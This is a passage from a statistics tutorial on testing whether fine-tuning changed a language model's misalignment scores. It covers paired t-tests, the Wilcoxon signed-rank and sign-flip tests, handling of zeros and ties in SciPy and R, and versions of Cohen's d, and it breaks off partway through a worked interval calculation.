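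γ (2t*² + 1) φ(t*) / (6√n)

Each tail should have a rate of 2.5%. For a skewness of 1, the formula gives:

| Questions | False finding that the model improved | False finding that the model got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

These figures are rough at n = 10, where the formula gives an impossible negative rate for a skewness of 2. The direction of the error is still clear, and it is the worse one for safety work. Positive skew makes the test too likely to show that a model improved and not likely enough to show that it got worse.

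Opinions on how many questions are enough differ widely, mainly because people measure the error differently. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) quotes a rule by Boos and Hughes-Oliver that 95% t-intervals cover the mean at least 94% of the time when n is at least (5.66 × skewness)². By that rule, ten questions are enough only if the skewness is below about 0.56. A skewness of 1 requires 32 questions, and a skewness of 2, that of the exponential distribution, requires 128. For that distribution, Hesterberg asks for about 5,000 observations, because he wants the error rate in each tail to be within a tenth of its intended value. Boos and Hughes-Oliver's rule limits only the total error, so too many errors in one tail can be offset by too few in the other. A researcher who will report which way the model changed should consider each tail separately.

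As an extreme example, suppose fine-tuning raises the score by 1 point on 90% of all possible questions and lowers it by 9 points on the other 10%, so the true mean change is zero. Suppose also that the researcher samples enough completions to measure each score almost exactly. A set of ten questions has a 35% chance of including none that got worse. All ten differences are then close to +1, the standard error is tiny, and the t-test shows a highly significant improvement. It shows a significant worsening only if at least five of the ten questions got worse, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

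In that example, the true mean change is zero, but fine-tuning still changed the scores on every question. If fine-tuning had no effect at all, the two scores on a question would be draws from the same distribution, and a D of +5 would be exactly as likely as a D of −5. The differences would then be symmetric around zero, however skewed the scores were.

Two simulations with separate groups show the same principle. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* compared two groups of ten highly skewed values and found fewer significant results than with normal data. The groups were the same size and came from the same distribution, so subtracting one mean from the other cancelled the skew. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) compared strongly skewed scores in a small group and a large one. The skew could not cancel, and the false-positive rate was 17%. Pairing resembles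 the first case because every question has one score from each model. A significant t-test is therefore fairly safe evidence that fine-tuning changed something, although the direction and size of the mean change are less certain when the differences are skewed.

Corrections for skewness work poorly with ten questions. The bootstrap t method, which resamples the data many times to estimate the distribution of t, was the most accurate of the methods Hesterberg compared. Owen studied samples of 2 to 20 and found that bootstrap t intervals were long and varied a lot in length. A popular alternative, the BCa bootstrap, gave shorter intervals that missed the true mean far too often, and Owen's own version falls between the two. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, models the largest and smallest observations separately, but the method needs at least 25 observations, or 50 in its standard form.

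A useful interval for a mean requires some assumption about the distribution. Percentages must lie between 0 and 100, and this is enough to construct an interval with guaranteed coverage. With ten questions, the simplest such interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is the mean difference plus or minus 86 points.

### Differences that are mostly zero

A fine-tune may affect only a few questions and leave the others at 0% for both models. Suppose it raises the score by the same amount on k of the ten questions and changes nothing else. The size of the rise cancels out of the formula, leaving t = √(9k / (10 − k)).

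| Questions that got worse | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.015 |

A model that went from 0% to 100% misaligned on three questions would have a p-value of 0.08, the same as a model that went from 0% to 1% on them. Both p-values are correct, because the t-test tests whether the mean change across all similar questions differs from zero. But a developer would want to know about the first model whatever the p-value, so the individual differences belong in the report too.

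False positives are rare with data like these. If each question's score has a 10% chance of changing, and changes are all the same size and equally likely to be up or down, a t-test on ten questions is significant about 0.15% of the time.

If all ten differences are zero, s_D is zero and t is undefined. Owen then treats the interval as a single point, a convention for simulations that would wrongly suggest certainty in a real study. Coarse measurement makes the problem more likely. Student encountered it because his height data were in whole inches, so some samples contained four identical values. A score based on three or four completions is just as coarse.

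### Does the case against the central limit theorem apply?

Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using intervals based on the central limit theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. For each kind of comparison, they simulated 20,000 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They drew the models' true accuracies at random, generated right-or-wrong answers, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. The intervals they criticise use the normal curve's 1.96, as Miller's do. Using 1.96 in the ten-question example would narrow the interval from 3.3–7.7 to 3.6–7.4 points.

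The t distribution fixes that part of the problem, but the rest of their criticism is about answers that can only be right or wrong. With 100 normally distributed observations, an interval based on 1.96 covers the true mean 94.7% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found coverage of 92.5% for a single model's accuracy, so most of the shortfall from 95% must come from the right-or-wrong answers. The variance of such answers depends on their mean and is smallest near 0% and 100%. If a model gives no misaligned answers to ten questions, the estimated variance is zero and the interval has zero width.

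For a single model, they recommend the Wilson interval, which is never centred on 0% or 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 0 misaligned answers out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28% and the Bayesian one from 0.2% to 28.5%, both far more sensible than an interval from 0% to 0%.

One of their experiments does cover paired comparisons, between models that tend to succeed on the same questions. Normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals were again much too narrow on small sets. Their recommended Bayesian method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weights each by how well it predicts the observed answers. In further simulations with fixed accuracies, the normal-approximation intervals performed about as well as the Bayesian ones when the two models were equally good, but worse as the gap between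 the models grew. This fits the argument about symmetry. The results give more reason to doubt the stated size of a change than to doubt a finding that there was one.

Bowyer and colleagues tried t-intervals only for unpaired models. Coverage improved, but they rejected the intervals as useless because on small sets they were wider than 1, and an interval from 0 to 1 would always be right. That comparison is too harsh because a difference between two accuracies can range from −1 to 1, a width of 2. The width of the t-intervals also comes mostly from having one answer per question. In the ten-question example, random variation in the answers alone would make the t-interval about 88 points wide with one completion per question, but only about 9 points wide with 100.

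Their simulations therefore do not measure how well a paired t-interval works on averaged scores, and their recommended intervals cannot simply replace it. The Wilson interval is for one model's proportion, and the paired Bayesian method requires one right-or-wrong answer per question from each model. A Bayesian model of both the questions and the completions would suit the data better, but the researcher would have to build it and make an assumption about how the effect of fine-tuning varies between questions. With ten questions, that assumption would strongly affect the result.

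Their warning does carry over to averaged scores near 0%. If a model's true misalignment rate is 0.5%, 100 completions contain 0.5 misaligned answers on average, and most scores will be 0% or 1%. Averaging then does little to make the data normal, and a t-interval is nearly as suspect as the intervals they tested. If the researcher can sample only one completion per question, their paired method is the better choice.

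### When to use it

The t-test is the right test when the mean difference matters most. A 50-point rise on one question adds as much to the mean as a 5-point rise on each of ten questions. If the questions are a fair sample of what users ask, the mean difference is the change in the percentage of users' questions that get a misaligned answer, which is usually what a company wants to know when deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model.

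The differences should also be roughly symmetric around their mean. Those in the example are, because they run evenly from 1 to 10, but ten differences are too few to establish symmetry. Testing for normality first is not a good substitute for thinking about the scores. A researcher who knows that most base scores are near 0% should expect skew even if the ten differences look symmetric.

Finally, no single question should dominate the result. In the sleep data, one patient gained 4.6 hours and nobody else gained more than 2.4. Leaving that patient out lowers the mean gain from 1.58 to 1.24 hours but raises t from 4.06 to 5.66, because the standard deviation falls proportionally more than the mean. The higher t doesn't justify deleting the patient. Müller notes that how to treat extreme observations depends on whether they are errors or part of the population under study. A mislabelled batch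 of completions is an error, but a question that really does trigger an extreme response from the fine-tuned model is part of the behaviour the researcher set out to measure, and it should stay in the data even if it makes the t-test less convincing.

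## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The t-test uses the size of every difference, so one extreme question can change both the mean and the standard deviation a great deal. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test limits that influence by replacing sizes with ranks. The calculation has four steps:

1. Drop every difference of zero. From here on, n is the number of differences left.
2. Rank those differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest.
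3. Give each rank the sign of its difference.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W+, and the ranks of the negative ones to get W−. Together they always come to n(n + 1)/2.

The differences in the ten-question example are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, so each difference is its own rank. All are positive, so W+ is 55 and W− is zero. If the fine-tuned model had scored 2 points lower than the base model on question 9, instead of 2 points higher, W− would be 2 and W+ would be 53. If it had scored either 11 or 60 points lower on question 10, that difference would get rank 10.

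Frank Wilcoxon, an American chemist, published the test in 1945 in a four-page paper, along with a similar test for two separate groups. The manual of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, reproduces one of his examples, the differences in height between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised corn plants. The data come from the same 15 pairs of Darwin's plants that Fisher had used to check the t-test. Thirteen of the differences are positive. The two negative ones have ranks 10 and 14, so W− is 24 and W+ is 96, and the p-value is 0.041.

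For a two-sided test, SciPy prints the smaller of the two rank sums, while the statistical language R always prints W+ and labels it V. In the ten-question example, SciPy would print 0 and R would print 55, but the p-value would be the same.

### Counting the sign patterns

If fine-tuning had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size. The n non-zero differences would then have 2ⁿ possible patterns of plus and minus signs, all equally likely. The p-value is the share of those patterns that give a W+ at least as far from the middle of its range as the observed W+.

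With three differences, the eight patterns give W+ values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A fourth difference doubles the list. Each old pattern appears once with the new difference negative, which leaves W+ unchanged, and once with it positive, which adds 4. If u_n(w) is the number of patterns of n signs that give W+ = w, then

u_n(w) = u_{n−1}(w) + u_{n−1}(w − n)

A program can use this rule to build up the whole distribution without listing every pattern.

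Ten differences have 1,024 possible patterns of signs. Only the all-positive pattern gives a W+ of 55, and only the all-negative pattern is equally extreme in the other direction, so p is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. In the variation where W− is 2, three patterns have a W− of 2 or less, and their three mirror images are just as extreme, so p is 6/1,024, or about 0.006.

The smallest possible p-value therefore depends only on the number of non-zero differences:

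| Non-zero differences | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p | Largest value of the smaller rank sum that gives p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | none |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 8 |

With fewer than six non-zero differences, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. If a model went from 0% to 100% misaligned on all five questions in a set, the p-value would be 0.0625. With six questions, all six must change in the same direction for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With ten, one question can change in the opposite direction from the other nine, provided its difference is not one of the two largest.

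These limits matter even more when a researcher compares several fine-tuned models with the same base. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With six questions and two comparisons, no result can be significant, because the threshold of 0.025 is below the smallest possible p-value. With ten questions, the same happens with 26 or more comparisons.

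The t-test has no such limit. Its p-value for the ten-question example was 0.0003, about a seventh of the Wilcoxon test's. This lower value depends on the normal curve being accurate far out in its tails, and ten differences are too few to confirm that.

For large n, programs replace the exact count with a normal curve with mean n(n + 1)/4 and variance n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. For ten differences, these are 27.5 and 96.25. The observed W+ of 55 is then 2.80 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a p-value of 0.005, two and a half times the exact value. The exact count takes a computer a fraction of a second at this size, so there is no reason to approximate.

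### The sign-flip permutation test

The same argument works without ranks. If fine-tuning had no effect, a difference of +8 could just as easily have been −8. A researcher can try every combination of signs on the original differences and count how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. This is now called the sign-flip permutation test. Fisher did it by hand with Darwin's plant data.

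In the ten-question example, the two tests give the same p-value because each difference equals its rank. They would also agree on any other ten positive differences, since no pattern of signs is more extreme than all positive. They can differ when the signs are mixed. On Darwin's plants, flipping the signs of the original differences gives a p-value of 0.053, compared with 0.041 for the Wilcoxon test. The two negative differences, −48 and −67, make up 21% of the total absolute difference and 20% of the total rank, so they count for slightly less after ranking.

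The gap can be much wider. If the fine-tuned model had improved by 11 points on question 10 and got worse on the other nine as before, the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.10 and the Wilcoxon test 0.084. If the improvement had been 60 points, the Wilcoxon p-value would still be 0.084, but the sign-flip p-value would be 1, because no pattern of signs would bring the mean closer to zero.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that includes the sign-flip test. For up to 12 questions, the library tries every pattern of sign flips. For larger sets it tries a random selection, which limits the p-value to a minimum of 1 in 10,000 when 9,999 patterns are used. The library also gives a bootstrap interval for the mean difference, since the test's p-value doesn't measure the size of the change.

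### What the null hypothesis says

The null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is that the differences are symmetric about zero. The SciPy manual and R's manual page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, both give this null hypothesis, and R's page also allows a centre other than zero. Many textbooks and tutorials instead describe the test as a comparison of medians.

Symmetry is a reasonable null hypothesis for a before-and-after comparison, because if fine-tuning changed nothing, the differences would be symmetric about zero even if the scores themselves were skewed. The differences can have different distributions across questions, and some will be noisier than others when base scores range from 4% to 76%. All sign patterns are still equally likely as long as each difference is symmetric about zero and the questions are independent.

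A small p-value is therefore evidence that the differences are not symmetric about zero. To conclude that their median is not zero, the researcher has to assume that the differences are symmetric about some value, which is then both their median and their mean.

Without that assumption, the test can reject the null hypothesis even when the median change is zero. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the score by up to 5 points on half of all possible questions and raises it by up to 50 points on the other half, with every value in each range equally likely. The median change is zero and the mean change is 11.25 points. With 30 questions, the Wilcoxon test would give a significant result about half the time. That result would be correct, because the model did change, but it would be wrong to report that the median rose.

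The SciPy manual makes the same mistake. It gives the correct null hypothesis, but then uses a one-sided test on the corn plants to confirm that the median difference is positive, without mentioning that this conclusion requires symmetry.

### The Hodges-Lehmann estimate and the rank-biserial correlation

Another way of calculating W+ shows more clearly what the test responds to. If there are no ties or zeros, W+ is the number of pairs of differences whose average is positive, including pairs of a difference with itself. This is because a pair's average has the same sign as the difference with the larger absolute value. For example, a positive difference with rank 7 has a positive average with itself and with each of the six differences smaller in absolute value, so it adds 7 to W+.

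The median of all these averages is the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the measure of shift that matches the Wilcoxon test. It estimates the pseudomedian, the median of the average of two randomly chosen differences. The ten differences in the example have 55 averages, and their median is 5.5 points. This equals the mean difference because the differences are spread evenly, but the two can differ widely when the differences are lopsided. In the case where the median change was zero and the mean change was 11.25 points, the pseudomedian is about 10.2 points.

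The same averages also give a confidence interval. With ten differences, a rank sum of 8 or less is significant, so the 95% interval runs from the ninth-smallest average to the ninth-largest. In the example, this is 3 to 8 points, slightly wider than the t-test's 3.3 to 7.7. R has an option to calculate both the estimate and the interval.

The rank-biserial correlation expresses the result on a scale from −1 to +1:

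rank-biserial correlation = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

The rank-biserial correlation measures how consistent the direction of change is, with more weight on larger changes. It is +1 in the ten-question example and (96 − 24)/120 = 0.6 for Darwin's plants. With ten non-zero differences, it must be at least about 0.71 in absolute value for the test to be significant. A fine-tune that raised every score by only a tenth of a point would also get +1, so a report should also give an estimate of the change in percentage points.

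### Zeros

So far, no two differences have been the same size and none has been zero. Misalignment scores are often much coarser. With 20 completions per question, a score can only be a multiple of 5%. If both models give misaligned answers 1% of the time, about 70% of the differences will be zero, compared with about 31% with 100 completions per question.

Wilcoxon's 1945 paper did not cover zeros, but he later recommended dropping them, as in the first step above. The statistician John Pratt showed in 1959 that this can produce an absurd result. For example, if thirteen questions give differences of 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18, dropping the zero gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034. If every difference is then half a point lower, the evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse should be weaker, but the p-value falls to 0.027. This happens because the former zero becomes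 a small negative difference with rank 1, which raises the other twelve ranks by one, and eleven of those twelve are positive.

Pratt's solution was to include the zeros when assigning ranks and then leave their ranks out of both sums. His method gives a p-value of 0.024 for the original thirteen differences and 0.027 after the shift, so the p-value rises, as it should. Neither method is always better at detecting real changes, and the statistician W. J. Conover found cases that favoured each.

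In a realistic evaluation, zeros may outnumber everything else. Suppose a researcher asks 20 questions with 20 completions each. Fourteen differences are zero, and the others are +5, +5, +10, +10, +15 and +20. Only six differences have a sign to flip, which gives 64 patterns, and the observed one is the most extreme. The exact p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, whether the zeros are dropped or ranked. Other calculations give different answers for the same data:

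| Method | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| Exact signed-rank test, with either treatment of zeros | 0.031 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | 0.031 |
| Normal approximation, zeros dropped | 0.027 |
| The same with a continuity correction | 0.035 |
| Normal approximation, Pratt's method | 0.015 |
| The same with a continuity correction | 0.016 |
| Paired t-test | 0.024 |

A continuity correction moves W+ half a point towards its mean because rank sums change in steps and the normal curve is continuous. All seven p-values are below 0.05. But if the researcher had compared two fine-tuned models with the base and lowered the threshold to 0.025, only the t-test and both versions of Pratt's approximation would be significant.

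Pratt's method does worst here because of the normal approximation, since the exact version of his test gives 0.031. With fourteen zeros below them, the six non-zero differences have ranks from 15.5 to 20. These ranks are so similar that W+ depends almost entirely on how many of the six differences are positive, and it behaves much like the number of heads in six coin tosses. The probability of six heads is 1/64, about twice what the normal curve gives for a result that extreme.

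Zeros have an even larger effect on the estimated size of the change. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate for these 20 questions is 10 points with the zeros dropped and 1.25 points with them included. The mean difference is 3.25 points and the median difference is zero. The 10-point figure describes only the questions that changed, so it would badly overstate the overall effect of the fine-tune. The rank-biserial correlation, which is +1, also leaves out the 14 unchanged questions. A report on such data should give the number of zeros beside any of these figures.

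The table of smallest p-values also matters when many differences are zero. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning raised four of ten scores by the same amount, the t-test gave a p-value of 0.04, but the exact Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests both give 0.125. If one score rises by 55 and the other nine don't change, those two tests give a p-value of 1.

### Ties

Differences of equal absolute size each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. In the 20-question case with zeros dropped, the two differences of +5 occupy ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The two differences of +10 each get 3.5.

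Okumura Lab's *Wilcoxonの符号付き順位検定*, a Japanese tutorial, works through a tie between differences of opposite sign. It uses the hours of sleep that Student's ten patients gained from the second drug, which include 0.1 and −0.1. These two each get rank 1.5, and the other differences are all positive, so W− is 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs, three have a W− of 1.5 or less: all positive, or only one of the tied pair negative. The two-sided test also counts the three patterns with every sign reversed, so the p-value is 6/1,024, or 0.006. Breaking the tie by giving the negative difference rank 1 would have lowered the p-value to 0.004.

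Ties change the set of possible rank sums, so the standard tables no longer apply. Another of Pratt's examples has the differences 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4. Using the tied ranks with every possible combination of signs gives a two-sided p-value of 0.22, while the standard table for seven untied ranks gives 0.30.

Rounding errors can hide ties. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 0.40 − 0.35 and 0.35 − 0.30 may come out slightly different and get different ranks. In an example from the SciPy manual, three of four differences should be tied, but rounding error changes the one-sided p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. The manual recommends rounding the differences before the test. If every question has the same number of completions, a researcher can also avoid the problem by subtracting counts of misaligned answers instead of proportions.

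### What SciPy and R do by default

The two programs treat zeros and ties differently, and R changed its method in 2026.

By default, SciPy drops zeros and applies no continuity correction. If there are no zeros or ties, it calculates exact p-values for up to 50 differences. With zeros or ties, it tries every sign pattern for up to 13 differences and uses the normal approximation above that. Zeros count toward the limit of 13, even though SciPy drops them from the test. The 20-question case therefore gets the approximate p-value of 0.027 instead of the exact 0.031, although its six nonzero differences have only 64 possible sign patterns.

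The error can be much larger. If 4 of 20 questions got worse by the same amount and the rest did not change, the default p-value would be 0.046, while the exact one is 0.125. The default can therefore produce a "significant" result from four non-zero differences, which no exact signed-rank test can do. According to the manual, the approximation may be inaccurate above the limit, and the cut-off is a compromise between speed and accuracy. The option called "exact" isn't a general solution because it uses the distribution for untied ranks. Removing the zeros first is better. In the 20-question case with six non-zero differences, SciPy then tries all 64 sign patterns.

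R used to switch to the normal approximation with a continuity correction whenever the data contained a zero or a tie, and it printed a warning that it could not compute an exact p-value. The approximation gives 0.035 for the 20-question case. R Project's *NEWS for R version 4.6.1* (2026) lists exact p-values for tied data among the new features of version 4.6.0. By default, R now calculates an exact p-value for fewer than 50 differences and includes zeros in the ranking, as Pratt proposed, so current versions give 0.031.

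Student's comparison of two sleep drugs shows how much the handling of zero and tied differences can matter. One patient slept equally long on both drugs, two slept 1.3 hours longer on the second, and all nine non-zero differences favour the second drug. The exact p-value is 2/512, or 0.004, but older versions of R gave 0.009.

CRAN's *check results fuzzyRankTests* (2025), from the main archive of R packages, compares old and new output for a data set with both zeros and ties. W+ rises from 66.5 to about 102 because the zeros now take the lowest ranks, which raises the ranks of the non-zero differences. The p-value barely changes, from 0.034 to 0.037, but the estimated shift falls from 2.5 to 2 and the 95% interval changes from 0.5–4.5 to 0–4. In another of CRAN's comparisons, the p-value rises from 0.059 to 0.0625, the minimum for five non-zero differences. Rerunning an old analysis can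 produce changes like these, so a published result should name the program and its version.

R's development version has two further changes. The R Project (2026) added one in May that treats nearly equal differences as ties and tiny differences as zeros, which removes most of the rounding problem. The other, starting with version 4.7.0, extends Pratt's treatment of zeros to the normal approximation. This is more consistent, but it will make the default less accurate for data that are mostly zeros. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions and gets the same six positive differences and 94 zeros. R doesn't use the exact method by default for a set this large, and the new approximation gives a p-value of about 0.014, less than half the exact 0.031. The researcher can still request the exact calculation.

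### Right-or-wrong answers

With one completion per question, a model's score on each question is either 0% or 100%, so D can only be −100, 0 or +100. After the zeros are dropped, the remaining differences all have the same absolute value and therefore the same rank. W+ then depends only on how many of them are positive, so the Wilcoxon test reduces to the sign test.

The sign test counts the positive and negative differences and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if each sign came from a coin toss. Statisticians call the same procedure the exact form of McNemar's test when the answers are right or wrong. Questions on which both models succeed or both fail drop out. Chandrahas's library uses this exact form when the models disagree on fewer than 25 questions. Above that it uses an approximation based on

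(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of questions on which only the first or only the second model succeeded.

The two models' totals are not enough for this test. Hashmat, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *IRTIQA*, tested a model called Gemma-4 31B before and after training that let it learn from tasks it had set itself. Each version had one attempt at 168 tasks in simulated everyday apps. In English, the share completed rose from 60.7% to 66.7%, or from 102 tasks to 112. (A higher score is better here.) The paper's paired tests compare languages, not models before and after training. Whether the ten extra tasks are a statistically significant gain depends on how many tasks only the untrained model completed:

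| Completed only after training | Completed only before training | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

All four rows have the same totals, 102 and 112. The improvement is significant only if the trained model failed no more than five of the tasks it had completed before training. A smaller model in the same study completed none of the 168 tasks before or after training, so every difference was zero. The test then has nothing to rank, and SciPy's normal approximation returns no p-value.

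A researcher can also apply the sign test to percentages, but it ignores the size of the differences. In Darwin's plant data, 13 of 15 differences are positive, but the two negative ones are among the largest. The sign test gives those two no extra weight, so its p-value is 0.007, compared with 0.041 for the Wilcoxon test. With 20 completions per question, reducing each question to a yes or a no usually throws away useful information.

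### When the Wilcoxon test is the right tool

The Wilcoxon test suits a researcher who wants to know whether scores generally moved in one direction, without letting one or two extreme questions decide the answer. In Student's sleep data, leaving out the patient with the largest gain, 4.6 hours, raised t from 4.06 to 5.66, which made the evidence for the drug look stronger. The exact Wilcoxon p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.008, so the evidence becomes weaker, as it should when the most favourable patient is removed.

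The Wilcoxon test is a poor choice when the average matters most, as it does for a company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model. The sign-flip test is then a better alternative to the t-test, because it keeps the sizes of the differences and gives an exact p-value without assuming normality. Both the sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests rely on symmetry under the null hypothesis, so neither can show that the mean rose if the differences are strongly skewed.

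The test needs at least six non-zero differences to reach significance. Ten are much better, because the result can still be significant if one question goes the other way. If base scores are near zero, the researcher should expect many zero differences and plan for more questions or completions. When the differences are normally distributed, the Wilcoxon test has only slightly less power than the t-test.

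Spark-LLM-Eval uses the Wilcoxon test by default for ordinal scores, such as a judge's rating of harmfulness from 1 to 5. But ranking the differences assumes that their sizes can be compared, for example that going from 1 to 3 is a bigger change than going from 4 to 5. If a move from "harmless" to "slightly harmful" might matter more than a move from "harmful" to "very harmful", the sign test is safer because it uses only the direction of each change.

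## Cohen's d for paired scores

Cohen's d measures the size of a change and is not a test. It has no p-value, and the number of questions does not appear in its formula. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it so that researchers could compare effects on different scales. With paired scores it has two common versions. d_z divides the mean difference by s_D, the standard deviation of the differences, and d_av divides it by a standard deviation pooled from s_b and s_f, those of the base and fine-tuned scores:

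d_z = mean(D) / s_D

d_av = mean(D) / √((s_b² + s_f²) / 2)

In the ten-question example, d_z is 5.5 / 3.03 = 1.82 and d_av is 5.5 / 24.31 = 0.23. Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the same change is very large by d_z and small by d_av. If a researcher writes only "Cohen's d", readers have to guess which version it is.

The paired t statistic is d_z multiplied by the square root of the number of questions, t = d_z × √n. In the example, 1.82 × √10 ≈ 5.74. The same d_z from only three questions would give a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.0003, so d_z alone does not show whether a result is significant.

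The value of t cannot be calculated from d_av and n alone, because d_av ignores the correlation r between the two models' scores. If the two sets of scores have equal standard deviations, then

d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

d_z equals d_av when r is 0.5, is larger when r is higher, and is smaller when r is lower. If only r changes in the example, and the means and standard deviations stay fixed, d_av stays at 0.23 but d_z rises from 0.16 at r = 0 to 0.51 at r = 0.9 and 1.82 at the actual r of 0.992. *Mean Differences*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, makes the same comparison with simulated data. There, raising r from 0.05 to 0.95 increases d_z from 0.31 to 1.24, while d_av stays at 0.43.

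### What each version measures

d_av compares the change with the spread between questions. A value of 0.23 means that fine-tuning raised the average score by about a quarter of the standard deviation between mild and provocative questions. d_z compares the average change with how much the change varies from one question to the next. A high d_z therefore means that the change was consistent, and a consistent change can be tiny. If every difference in the example were a hundredth of its size, the mean rise would be only 0.055 points and d_av would be 0.002, but d_z would still be 1.82. The rank-biserial correlation has the same weakness.

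Probabilities make the contrast easier to see. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a conversion called the common language effect size, which assumes normal distributions. For the ten-question example, it gives a 97% chance that the fine-tuned model scores worse than the base model on the same randomly chosen question. If each model gets its own randomly chosen question, that chance is only 56%, because differences in how provocative the questions are affect the scores far more than fine-tuning does. Both figures are correct, but the 97% is more relevant to what fine-tuning did. It doesn't show how much worse the answers got.

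### The dispute over which one to report

Psychologists have argued about this since at least 1996, when Dunlap and colleagues objected to d_z. As Lakens describes their argument, a high correlation reduces the standard error, which makes the effect easier to detect but no larger, so d_z overstates the effect.

Dunlap and colleagues also reported that many researchers had mistakenly put a paired t into d = t × √(2/n), the formula for two separate groups of size n. In the ten-question example, this gives 2.57, which is √2 times d_z and about eleven times d_av. When the standard deviations are equal, the correct conversion is d_av = t × √(2(1 − r)/n), so a reader who knows only t and n cannot calculate d_av without r.

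Lakens accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion that d_z is inflated. He calls the assumption behind that conclusion "designism", the belief that studies with separate groups are the natural kind and that every effect size should match theirs. His counterexample is research on how people slow down after making an error. That question only makes sense within one person, so there will never be a study with separate groups to compare it with, and d_z is reasonable to report. He still generally advises reporting d_av, partly because readers can calculate d_z from t and n.

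Morris and DeShon (2002) discuss meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many studies. They allow either version, depending on whether the question is about change within individuals or differences between groups, but say researchers must convert all the results to one version before combining them. The conversion requires the correlation, which is often missing from papers.

In *A study of confidence intervals for Cohen’s dp in within-subject designs*, Cousineau and Goulet-Pelletier (2021) take a stricter view and would avoid d_z altogether. They argue that a study's design should affect the width of the confidence interval but not the effect size, so the benefit of pairing should appear as a narrower interval.

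Even d_av depends on the design. Westfall's *Five different “Cohen’s d” statistics for within-subject designs* compares five versions of d on simulated data in which 25 people each give 50 responses in each of two conditions, the same structure as 25 questions with 50 completions from each model. Dividing by the standard deviation of individual responses gives a d of 0.25. Averaging each person's responses first, as d_av does, gives 0.84. The d_z is 1.35, and the mistaken conversion from t gives 1.91. The fifth version, which uses the variation left over after a statistical model accounts for differences between people, gives 0.26. Westfall prefers the first version because it does not depend on how many responses each person gives.

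For misalignment scores, Westfall's preferred version would use the standard deviation of single completions, each scored as 0% or 100%. In the ten-question example, that standard deviation is 49.4 points, and d is 0.11. But when every score is 0% or 100%, the standard deviation depends only on the average, so this d adds no information beyond the two averages, 40.0% and 45.5%.

d_z is a poor measure of size here because it mixes the size of a change with its consistency and, as shown below, with the number of completions. Comparability with unpaired studies is a weaker reason to reject it, since researchers nearly always give both models the same questions and Lakens's exception therefore seems to cover fine-tuning. d_z is useful for planning a study, where the variability of the differences matters. Someone who wants a standardised measure of size should report d_av, name it, and give the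 correlation so that readers can convert it.

The labels are also inconsistent in research on language models. In *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) use "Cohen's d" to mean d_z. They warn that its value depends on the size of the evaluation unit, the group of test items that gets a single score. If the differences are independent, averaging 15 sentences into each unit multiplies d_z by √15, or nearly four, but t stays about the same because there are one-fifteenth as many units.

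### Small-sample correction and intervals

In small samples, d is too large on average, because an underestimated standard deviation inflates it just as it inflates t. Hedges' correction multiplies d_z by

1 − 3 / (4(n − 1) − 1)

With ten questions, the factor is 1 − 3/35 = 0.914, which reduces d_z from 1.82 to about 1.66. With 50 questions, the correction lowers d_z by 1.5%. Researchers often call the corrected value Hedges' g. Zhu and colleagues use 4n − 9 in the denominator instead, which suits two separate groups with n observations in total. For ten pairs, their formula corrects slightly too much and gives 1.64.

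Lakens corrects d_av for bias with a factor of 0.958, based on all 20 scores, and notes that some bias remains. When the two models' scores have a correlation near 1, the second model's scores add almost no information about the spread. Cousineau and Goulet-Pelletier allow for this by using 2(n − 1)/(1 + r²) degrees of freedom, which gives 9.07 in the example, compared with 9 for one model's scores alone. The corrected d_av is about 0.22 with Lakens's factor and 0.21 with 9.07 degrees of freedom.

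The correction removes a bias but leaves the uncertainty, which is much larger. An interval for d_z uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes how t varies from study to study when the true d_z is not zero. Its noncentrality parameter is the true d_z times √n. For the example:

1. Start from t = 5.74 with 9 degrees of freedom.
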